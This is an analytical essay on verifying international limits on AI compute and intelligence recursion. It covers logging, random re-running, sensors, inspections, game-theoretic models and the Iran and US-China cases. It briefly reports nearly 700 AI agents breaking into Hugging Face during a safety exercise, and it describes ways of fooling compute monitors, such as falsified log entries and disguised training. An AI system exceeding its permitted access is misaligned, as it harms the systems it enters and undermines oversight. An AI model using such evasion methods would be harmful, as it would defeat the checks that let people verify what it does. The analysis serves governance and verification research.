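Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips. Inspectors compare the sample with what the declared job should have sent. Both sides must trust the tap, because B might tamper with it and A might use it to spy. They could agree on a simple design that both have examined, and dismantle a few taps at random. But nobody has worked out how to prove from the intercepted data that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. Tapping every link between chips would also mean redesigning the hardware that connects them.

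Analogue sensors measure power draw, temperature or electromagnetic signals from outside the chip. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing was done, then subtract the declared work, which they check by repeating samples of it on separate, secure computers. They need to trust only their sensors, the sealed enclosures and those computers. They still have no reliable way to convert power into operations, and no tests that would expose every record designed to fool them.

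The other three layers rely mainly on people. In a whistleblower programme, employees could privately read some of their employer's declarations, meet inspectors regularly and earn a reward for reporting a lie. In interviews, staff who know of a violation would have to lie convincingly to an inspector to hide it. National intelligence services could look for evidence without B's consent, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from such services instead of finding them itself.

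These methods need little new technology, but they work only if B can't silence or hand-pick everyone who knows. That could be many people, since OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. The numbers may fall as AI does more of the work, though Baker and colleagues expect that managers and data-centre maintenance staff could remain.

### Repeating a random sample of the work

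Inspectors can check a long record without reading most of it. The procedure has four steps:

1. B's computers record every job, including the code, the data and the results.
2. B gives the inspectors a hash of each entry, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the entry. B keeps the entries themselves.
3. The inspectors draw entries at random, and B must produce them. The hashes show whether B has changed anything.
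4. A secure computer repeats the work in those entries and reports only whether the results match.

The draw of entries to check must come after B has handed over the hashes, and B must be unable to predict it. Otherwise B could record those entries accurately and falsify the rest.

Let x be the share of entries that are false, and s the number of entries that inspectors repeat. A random entry is honest with probability 1 − x. If the record is much longer than the sample, all s entries are honest with probability (1 − x)<sup>s</sup>. The chance of catching at least one false entry is therefore

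1 − (1 − x)<sup>s</sup>.

If 1 percent of the entries in a record are false and inspectors repeat 300 chosen at random, the probability that they find at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 percent. This assumes that every check is perfect and that the record is complete. The probability does not depend on the length of the record, so 300 samples work as well on nine million entries as on ninety thousand.

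Under this formula, the inspectors have the advantage whenever a single discovery is enough to expose B, because B has to escape detection on every draw. The test-ban negotiators of 1963 had no such advantage, because one secret explosion among many tremors is a single false entry. A large training run, by contrast, leaves false entries on every server it uses for as long as it lasts.

The table applies the formula to a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of peak speed, which performs about 10<sup>26</sup> operations a month. Each entry covers one hour of work by an eight-chip server, so the site produces nine million entries a month.

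| Forbidden run | Share of the month's work | Samples for a 95% chance of detection | Time to repeat them on one server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10% | 30 | 30 hours |
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 1% | 310 | 13 days |
| 10<sup>23</sup> operations | 0.1% | 3,100 | 4 months |

Five servers could therefore check a site of 12,500 for a run as small as 10<sup>23</sup> operations. This is a best case, because it assumes each entry includes everything the server received from its neighbours, which network taps would have to capture. Without taps, inspectors would have to repeat all the training between two saved copies of the model, which takes much more computing per sample.

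The formula also applies to people who might report a violation. If each person who knows about it has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 94 percent with 287 people and 18 percent with 20, so B has good reason to keep a forbidden project small.

### Imperfect checks

If a check detects a false entry only half the time, 300 samples catch an operator that falsifies 1 percent of its entries 78 percent of the time, and inspectors need 600 to get back to 95 percent. Taking more samples is an easy fix, but it makes false alarms more common. Rerunning a computation doesn't always give identical results, because some AI computations depend on the type of chip and on small random variations. If one honest entry in a thousand fails to match, a fully compliant operator will still fail at least one of 300 checks 26 percent of the time.

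Inspectors can deal with random faults by repeating any entry that fails. If the errors are independent, an honest entry fails twice only one time in a million, and the chance of a false alarm over 300 samples drops to about 0.03 percent. Repetition doesn't help if the mismatch has a lasting cause, such as a difference between B's chips and the inspectors'. Baker and colleagues think that operators can control the randomness with little overhead when a finished model answers questions. For training, they cite only a few experiments, in which the randomness was small compared with the signs of cheating.

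A false entry can also pass the check. B might submit "training code" that copies in the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of a finished model hidden in the training data. Rerunning this code would give exactly the declared result. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring B to start from random weights and to use its training data in a random order that they can verify. They can also test whether each saved copy of the model has memorised the data it was most recently trained on, as genuinely trained models do. These defences are rules of thumb that have had limited testing. A random order is also impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning.

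### Accounting for every chip-hour

Random re-running tests only the jobs B recorded. If B leaves a forbidden job out of the record, x is zero and no number of samples will find it. Inspectors therefore also have to show that the declared work accounts for nearly all the computing the site could have done.

Inspectors would find it difficult to check declared computation against what the chips performed, because useful output varies so much. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip may use anything from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its theoretical capacity, depending on the job and how well engineers have set it up. Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The gap may have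 an innocent explanation, but it is large enough to hide five forbidden runs of 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Inspectors could assume that B works efficiently and treat any shortfall as suspicious. If they assume that good engineers reach 50 percent of capacity and B honestly reaches 40, a fifth of its chip-hours will appear to be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help inefficient operators improve, though this would give technical assistance to a rival.

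A small percentage error can leave a lot of computing power unaccounted for. If inspectors can account for 90 percent of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the remaining 10,000 could perform a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in three days. At Colossus 2, which has 1.1 million, an error of only 1 percent would leave 11,000. Baker and colleagues accept that methods that work from outside the chip are suited to situations where a small undeclared share does not matter.

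Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors get round the accounting problem by dividing a site into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. The slow connections could carry text, so a model running in a pod could still answer users' questions, but not the data that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors could use cameras and visits to check that nobody had changed the cables, without seeing any code. However, the slow connections might prevent a site from serving images or video, and new training methods could make large runs possible across them.

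A single pod can also do a good deal of training. At 40 percent of peak speed, 128 H100s reach 10<sup>23</sup> operations in about 23 days. More importantly for a ban on intelligence recursion, AI systems that do research run the same way a chatbot does, which the pods allow. Slow connections would hinder a recursion only when it needed to train a large new model.

### What three designs ask of the inspected state

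The three proposals that describe on-site checks in most detail differ mainly in how they make up for technology that does not exist yet.

Scher and Thiergart rely on inspectors having access to the site. Inspectors who can read the code on its chips can classify its work without new hardware, but the inspected state loses much of its secrecy. As a compromise, inspectors could read the code briefly while measuring the chips' power draw and network traffic during approved work. Afterwards they would watch only those measurements, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. Without comparing the measurements with the code, B could disguise training as question-answering by running it perhaps 20 percent slower, a delay that a determined state could easily accept. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that inspectors live on site and have limited contact with their home country.

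*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to protect B's secrets without requiring both sides to trust the same chip. Simple taps, which nobody can reprogram, record the traffic inside B's data centre, and A receives only hashes of it. B stores the traffic and must later feed randomly chosen parts of it into an isolated computer system on site, which releases only an answer in an agreed format. Several devices from different suppliers do the same calculation, so a rigged device's result would differ from the others. Guards, cameras and inspections protect the equipment.

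The draft sets ambitious goals for what inspectors should be able to detect. The hardest case is detecting when someone uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. If one request in a million is forbidden, inspectors need about three million samples for a 95 percent chance of finding one, which may be why the draft's expected screening volume is millions of jobs a day. A rule against recursion would raise a similar problem, since inspectors would have to tell from samples of AI research whether people or other AI systems had set the tasks. The draft's rules about AI use would at least give inspectors the right kind of data.

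The draft borrows the term "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A state that wants to stay in an agreement while cheating must avoid discovery every time, so to deter it, the probability of detection times the penalty for getting caught only has to exceed the expected gain. This is close to the observability condition. The draft also warns that B may blame a mismatch on a faulty chip, and that an inspector who treats every fault as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. It recommends testing the system for typical faults first and agreeing on steps for investigating a mismatch. Baker and colleagues list such steps, from requests for clarification and more intrusive checks to a temporary pause of the cluster. A state that threatens sabotage needs these steps even more, because they let it respond to an alarm before resorting to an attack.

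MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* combines the strictest rules with the least reliance on new technology. Besides its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, it requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Members would move all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access. Monitoring would first establish whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. Members would develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips to reduce the number of inspections. In approved training runs, inspectors would check that developers used only permitted methods, since a new algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

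If inspectors can't be sure what some hardware is doing, the draft requires its owners to switch it off, and inspectors then confirm that it stays off. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes from this that monitored sites remain controllable even when better monitoring fails, but that is true only while B cooperates. Inspectors can't cut the power to a building that B's army controls, though they can report that B has refused to switch off the hardware.

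The agreement's exemption for small clusters is generous compared with its own limits. Sixteen H100s, the largest group allowed outside monitored sites, would pass the 10<sup>22</sup> threshold for approval in about 18 days at 40 percent of peak speed. According to the draft, the computing needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, in two years 16 chips could do what takes 144 today, which is one reason the agreement restricts research as well as hardware. Inspectors would check compliance with the research restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

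*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements, including these two and the one by Baker and colleagues. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work.

### Lead times, costs and pilots

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each measure would take to design and put in place.

| Measure | Estimated lead time | What B must open to inspectors |
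|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and counts by inspectors | Under 1 year | Buildings |
| Slow connections between pods | Under 1 year | Buildings and network equipment |
| Joint control of what enters and leaves a site | Under 2 years | Gates and perimeter |
| Power and traffic patterns, compared with approved work | Under 2 years | Code, temporarily |
| Re-running of declared work | 1–5 years | Full records, inside a secure facility |
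| Chips that report their location | 2–4 years | Chips with an internet connection |
| Secure processors and sealed enclosures added to chips | 2–5 years | Hardware |

These figures assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and most are low-confidence estimates. The estimate for compute accounting is under a year, but that depends on identifying the declared work, which re-running may not be able to do for several years. A government that wants to rely on re-running should therefore start work on it well before negotiations begin. If it needed a monitoring system within months, it would have to use people, cameras, chip counts and slow connections.

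No one has published a measured cost for a complete system. The target in the low-trust draft is less than 10 percent of the price of the inspected hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. For 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits would be $300 million and $30 million. Large-scale monitoring might also require millions of sensors, one per chip, though one per rack would be enough if inspectors accepted larger errors.

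Research spending has been far smaller. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure devices that could enforce rules on AI chips, and say that a funder announced a further $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025. Even the upper total, $14.1 million, would buy only about 470 H100s. Baker and colleagues also wrote that, as of early 2025, little or no work was being done on most of the specific problems they identified.

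Some verification methods have been tried in practice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on a pilot that ran safety tests confidentially. It used Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. Developers have also released an open-source tool that can certify, in a limited way, how someone trained a model. Both are evidence that the software can work between parties that broadly cooperate, but neither was tested against an attack by the government that owns the building.

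### What inspections change in the game

In the basic inspection game, random re-running mainly raises d, the probability that a check reveals a violation. In the running example, raising d from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the violation rate from 1.6 to 1.3 percent. Automation lowers c, the cost of a check, and could reduce violations further, because the violation rate falls in proportion to c. A treaty body that commits itself to an inspection rate would already deter B completely in this example, so cheaper checks would only save it money.

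Inspections may help a state that threatens sabotage most by reducing false alarms. In an earlier example, 5 percent of projects were forbidden and only 49 percent of alarms were right, while A needed to be at least 71 percent sure before attacking. If inspections detected 95 percent of violations and raised false alarms at 1 percent of complying sites, 83 percent of alarms would be right. A might then respond to nine alarms in ten instead of half. If 70 percent of its attacks still succeeded, P, the probability that A stops a violation, would rise from 0.315 to about 0.6, mostly because A would respond to more alarms.

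| Mechanism | Raises d at declared sites | Lowers c | Reduces false alarms | Helps against undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates from chips | Yes, if B can't forge them | Yes, once secure chips exist | Yes | Only if chips refuse to run without a licence |
| Network taps | Yes | Partly, installation is expensive | Yes | No |
| Sensors and compute accounting | Partly, large sites leave large gaps | Partly | No, inefficient operators look guilty | No |
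| Random re-running | Yes, for work in the record | Yes, samples are small | Yes, if inspectors repeat failed entries | No |
| Slow connections between pods | Yes for large training runs, no for recursion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chip counts and cameras | Only against moving or swapping chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, by limiting the chips B can hide |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Yes, if enough people know | Partly | Partly, as a second source | Yes |

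Of the technical layers, only chips that need a licence to run could stop work at a site that inspectors never found. Baker and colleagues warn that whoever issues the licences could misuse them to shut down permitted work, and propose that several parties approve any shutdown. If B accepted these chips from A, it would be installing the means of sabotage in its own data centres.

If inspectors can't find hidden sites, better checks at declared sites may only move the violation elsewhere. Against a state that hides its sites carefully, the three outside sources in the earlier example had a 27 percent chance of detection. With the same response rate and success rate as above, P at a hidden site is 0.27 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.17, which is below the 0.2 needed to deter B in the running example. B would then comply at every site that inspectors visit and violate at one they don't know about.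 Counting chips makes a hidden violation harder, because B can't use chips at a hidden site if inspectors have sealed them in a declared one. But even a 1 percent error in the count of China's chips would leave enough for a site of 10,000 chips.

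## How being watched changes the incentive to hide, harden or agree

The calculations so far have treated how well A can observe B as a fixed number, but B controls much of it. B can admit inspectors or refuse them, put its chips in a known building or a hidden one, and guard its laboratories loosely or tightly. It makes these choices knowing that A will draw conclusions from them.

### When the observer is also the attacker

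Under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's inspectors don't choose the response to what they find. They report to a board of 35 states, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. Under a threat of sabotage, A reads the report and also decides whether to attack and where to aim. A visit that confirms B's compliance may also show A where the power lines enter the building, who works there and how B's best models work.

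Inspections can make A more willing to attack, even if A means to be fair. In an earlier example, attacks succeeded 70 percent of the time, and A would attack only when it was at least 71 percent sure that B's project was forbidden. If A learned enough about the site from inspections to raise its success rate to 90 percent, it would need to be only 56 percent sure.

Better evidence has the opposite effect. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, A's chance of disabling a complying project after each check falls from 1.75 percent to about 0.8 percent, even if A responds to nine alarms in ten and aims better. So a complying B is safer if it opens its sites, provided A attacks only when it believes B has broken the rule. Opening them is riskier if A wants to set B back anyway and has refrained only because it didn't know how.

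### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use a model to explain why states so rarely agree to limit arms, even though a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. They argue that monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may be too dangerous for the other.

In each period of the model, A and B divide something they both want. A can offer B a share or take a costly action against it, which may be a war, a limited strike or an arms race. B can secretly invest in arms, which costs k per period and succeeds with probability λ. Under a deal, B agrees not to arm and A offers it a larger share. If A catches B arming, the deal ends.

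B keeps the deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − V) − k.

Here δ is what a payoff of 1 next period is worth today, and τ is the probability that A detects an attempt to arm. S is what the two sides together gain by keeping the deal, N is what B can get once it is armed, and V is what B gets if the deal collapses. The right side is B's temptation to cheat. The left side is the most A can take away from B, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, because it either succeeds or gets caught first. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the transparency requirement.

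Suppose δ is 0.9, so that peace is worth 10 to the two sides together. If the deal collapses, A attacks, which leaves A with 6 and B with 2, so S is 2. An armed B would get 9. Arming costs 0.1 per period and succeeds 20 percent of the time. The condition is then

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 2 ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 × 7 − 0.1,

which holds if τ is at least 0.56. If A's spies and satellites can detect that many attempts, no inspections are necessary. If they detect only 20 percent, B has to open up.

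Opening up brings in a second condition, the security requirement. Let W be A's payoff from attacking B with the help of what inspections have revealed. The deal must give A at least as much as it could get that way, and give B at least as much as it could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. There is enough to satisfy both only if

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ),

where V is still B's payoff from before it opened. With these numbers, W can be at most 6.7. Inspections may therefore improve A's prospects in an attack by 0.7 and no more.

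The table shows how the two conditions interact. It assumes that whatever A gains in an attack, B loses.

| A's gain in an attack for each 10 points of added detection | Detection needed to deter B | Most that B can safely allow | Deal possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 61% | 91% | Yes |
| 0.15 | 64% | 67% | Barely |
| 0.20 | 67% | 56% | No |

If inspections reveal nothing of military use, Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is always possible, however great B's temptation and however slow A's response. This is more hopeful than the observability condition, under which no imperfect threat deters B if the gain is large enough. The results differ because A in their model also rewards B for complying, which a threat of sabotage alone does not do. If B keeps a reward R unless A stops a violation, the lowest P that deters falls to G/(G + L + R), ignoring mistaken attacks. In the critics' case,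 with a gain of 100 and a loss of 5, a reward of 45 would lower the required P from 0.95 to 0.67.

A and B would each inspect and be inspected. Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both sides can arm and monitor each other.

### What happened in arms control

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three episodes that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships were huge, took years to build and stood in open dockyards, so each navy could count the others' battleships without inspections. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have exposed its military weakness, which a minister called the "bareness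 of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

Negotiations to freeze Soviet and American missiles failed in 1964, but similar ones succeeded a few years later, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles still needed inspectors, because mobile launchers can be hidden from satellites. American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that they couldn't accept this themselves, and the final version was narrower. The United States devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the designs of permitted ones.

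Iraq in the 1990s is the closest parallel to a sabotage threat, because the United States was also trying to bring down the government it wanted to inspect. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have shown how to reach him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to his palaces or to sites connected with that office. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. A could make the same mistake if it follows the earlier advice to treat a refused visit as evidence.

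The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was mostly from what officials said about it, and officials who want a deal may play down the risks. Soviet leaders came to regard inspections as harmless in the mid-1980s, when much else in Soviet policy was also changing. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make agreements possible. The contrast between battleships and aircraft is harder to attribute to political change, because the same governments considered both at the same time.

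### Whether security can be both tight and loose

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when the restricted activity is small, quick, similar to civilian work and close to other secrets. By this test, a large data centre resembles a battleship. It takes years to build and outsiders can photograph it, so inspections of its size would tell an attacker little new. An intelligence recursion is more like the aircraft factory, because inspectors would have to examine the research itself, and the same records would contain the company's most valuable methods.

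*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that a sabotage regime requires security at the main AI projects to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. The paper lists whether security will be at that level as an open question. It predicts high visibility while leading models need many thousands of chips, but warns that this could change.

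Such a band probably exists, since a major intelligence service can break into places that criminals can't. But nothing keeps B inside it. A service that can see a project can often steal from it too, so B has good reason to keep adding protection after it has shut out the criminals. Safety is another reason. When OpenAI moved its Astra experiments to more secure systems, any foreign service that had been watching the old ones would have lost sight of the experiments.

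B could widen the band by locking up its weights and research methods while leaving its buildings, power supplies and chip counts open to view. That would be enough to verify a cap on equipment, but a recursion would stay hidden.

Hendrycks and Khoja count hardening, together with a refusal to talk, as evidence of hostile intent. Hardening alone is weaker evidence when more complying projects also harden. Suppose that 5 percent of projects are forbidden and that 90 percent of those harden. If 10 percent of complying projects also harden, a hardened project has a 32 percent chance of being forbidden. If 60 percent do, because they fear thieves, the chance is only about 7 percent, and the refusal to talk would have to supply most of the evidence.

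### Inspections in Iran after the strikes

Iran, which Hendrycks and Khoja use as a comparison for MAIM, offers some evidence of how attacks affect later inspections. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). No inspector has visited the bombed sites since.

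Elsewhere in Iran, access at first recovered. In November 2025 Rafael Grossi, the director general of the IAEA, told its board that inspectors were back and had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had not hit. War broke out again on 28 February 2026, with new strikes on nuclear sites. Grossi told the board in June 2026 that the conflict had a "detrimental effect on the nuclear safeguards regime". Murphy reports that by November, inspectors had spent the past quarter only at the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

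The most important thing inspectors lost track of was Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent. Before the first strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of it, containing about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn such material into weapon parts within weeks, and its inspectors have not seen Iran's stock for about 18 months. In a report of 13 November 2026, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency called the situation "unprecedented" and said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material.

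The two sides disagree about why inspectors have not returned. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say that no technical reason prevents a return. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi calls access "Iran's legal obligation". *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, says holding Iran responsible means blaming the victim. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* quotes a deputy foreign minister who rules out visits to the damaged sites until the war ends for good and Iran's conditions are met.

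Iran may be protecting itself from further attacks, hiding material, bargaining, or doing all three, and one case isn't enough to tell which. The pattern still matches the trade-off, since the sites an attacker would most want to know about are the ones that stayed closed. The same Arabic report says that Grossi had seen no sign in October of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities. The attacks seem to have disabled the buildings, but the material Iran could move went out of sight.

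An attack could also lead B to close its sites and scatter its chips. If this halved A's chance of detecting a violation, P would fall from the earlier 0.315 to below the 0.2 needed to deter B's next attempt.

### The threat as a route to inspection

Hendrycks and Khoja draw nearly the opposite conclusion about threats in general. They think states won't hurry to build verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence gives them one. Wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt that nobody could enforce, but they would probably prefer seeing into each other's projects and having some leverage over them to a race that each side treats as a national emergency. Pressure could bring in reluctant states.

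Coe and Vaynman's formulas support this argument more than one might expect. The surplus S is what both sides lose when a deal collapses, so a more destructive conflict makes a deal more attractive. The last row of the table allowed no deal, but if conflict lowered each side's payoff by a further 0.4, detection of 40 percent would deter B, and B could safely allow up to 92 percent.

The opposite happens if the threat mainly makes attacking easier for A. If A's payoff from an attack in the first row, where inspections revealed least, rises from 6 to 6.4 and B's stays the same, A needs to detect 86 percent of attempts, but B can safely allow only 51 percent. A danger that both sides dread can therefore lead to inspections, while easy, deniable sabotage discourages them. The lower rungs of MAIM's ladder, such as covert cyberattacks, appeal to states because the attacker loses little by using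 them. They are therefore a greater concern than missiles for anyone who wants the threat to produce inspections.

If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, we should expect states to become more willing to open their data centres as threats against them become more credible. If the trade-off dominates, we should instead expect states under threat to close the sites that matter most, and rivals to agree only on what they can already see for themselves or on inspections designed to reveal very little.

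Iraq fits the second prediction better, since it admitted inspectors under pressure but obstructed them where its leaders felt exposed. So far, Iran does too. But neither country could threaten the United States as China can, and the argument for MAIM concerns rivals with leverage over each other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests researching what might turn a sabotage regime into a verified agreement, such as credible promises of non-aggression and shared benefits. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, non-aggression promises would make it safer for B to open up, and shared benefits would reward it for doing so.

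### Steps towards consented observation

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI risks in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as a trap. The newspaper attributes the revival of talks in 2026 to shared alarm at Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, so fear of the technology seems to have done more than fear of sabotage to restart them.

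At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that they reached no formal agreement on AI. The analyst Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects one trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

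Such a channel could prevent a mistaken attack. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the American government, and a quick message could have corrected this. The channel would reduce E, the chance of a mistaken response, but do little for detection, because it carries only what the sender chooses to report after something has gone wrong. A recursion that runs smoothly causes no incident to report. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information, since a frank report also reveals what a laboratory's systems can do.

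In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent says he expects the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Sharing it would show each side how the other tests for danger, which may help them agree on a threshold later. It wouldn't reveal the results for any particular model, and a model kept for internal use might never reach a pre-release test.

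After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks mentions this. Neither side could check from outside whether the other was complying, because a commander who approves whatever a machine recommends looks much like one who thinks it over.

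Other policies are making observation harder. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips for China, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy, as it tried to build its own. Foreign chip sellers and data centre operators keep records of chips and computing time that an American agency might see. Chips that China makes and runs at home leave fewer such records, so restrictions that slow China may also make it harder to get the accurate count that a cap would need.

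Oversight within one country could produce much better information, but a rival wouldn't automatically receive it. An outside evaluator working inside a laboratory could see how much of the research AI systems do by themselves, which satellites can't show. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own safety rules, though those rules might not forbid what a rival fears. Both would normally report to the company, its government or the public, and a rival might suspect that the government had edited the reports it received.

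To be useful to a rival, an evaluator would have to answer an agreed question, such as whether people still set the research tasks, and pass on nothing else. Coe and Vaynman recommend a third-party monitor of this kind. In principle it would remove the trade-off, but both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep spies out, and the inspectors in Iraq failed to keep spies out.
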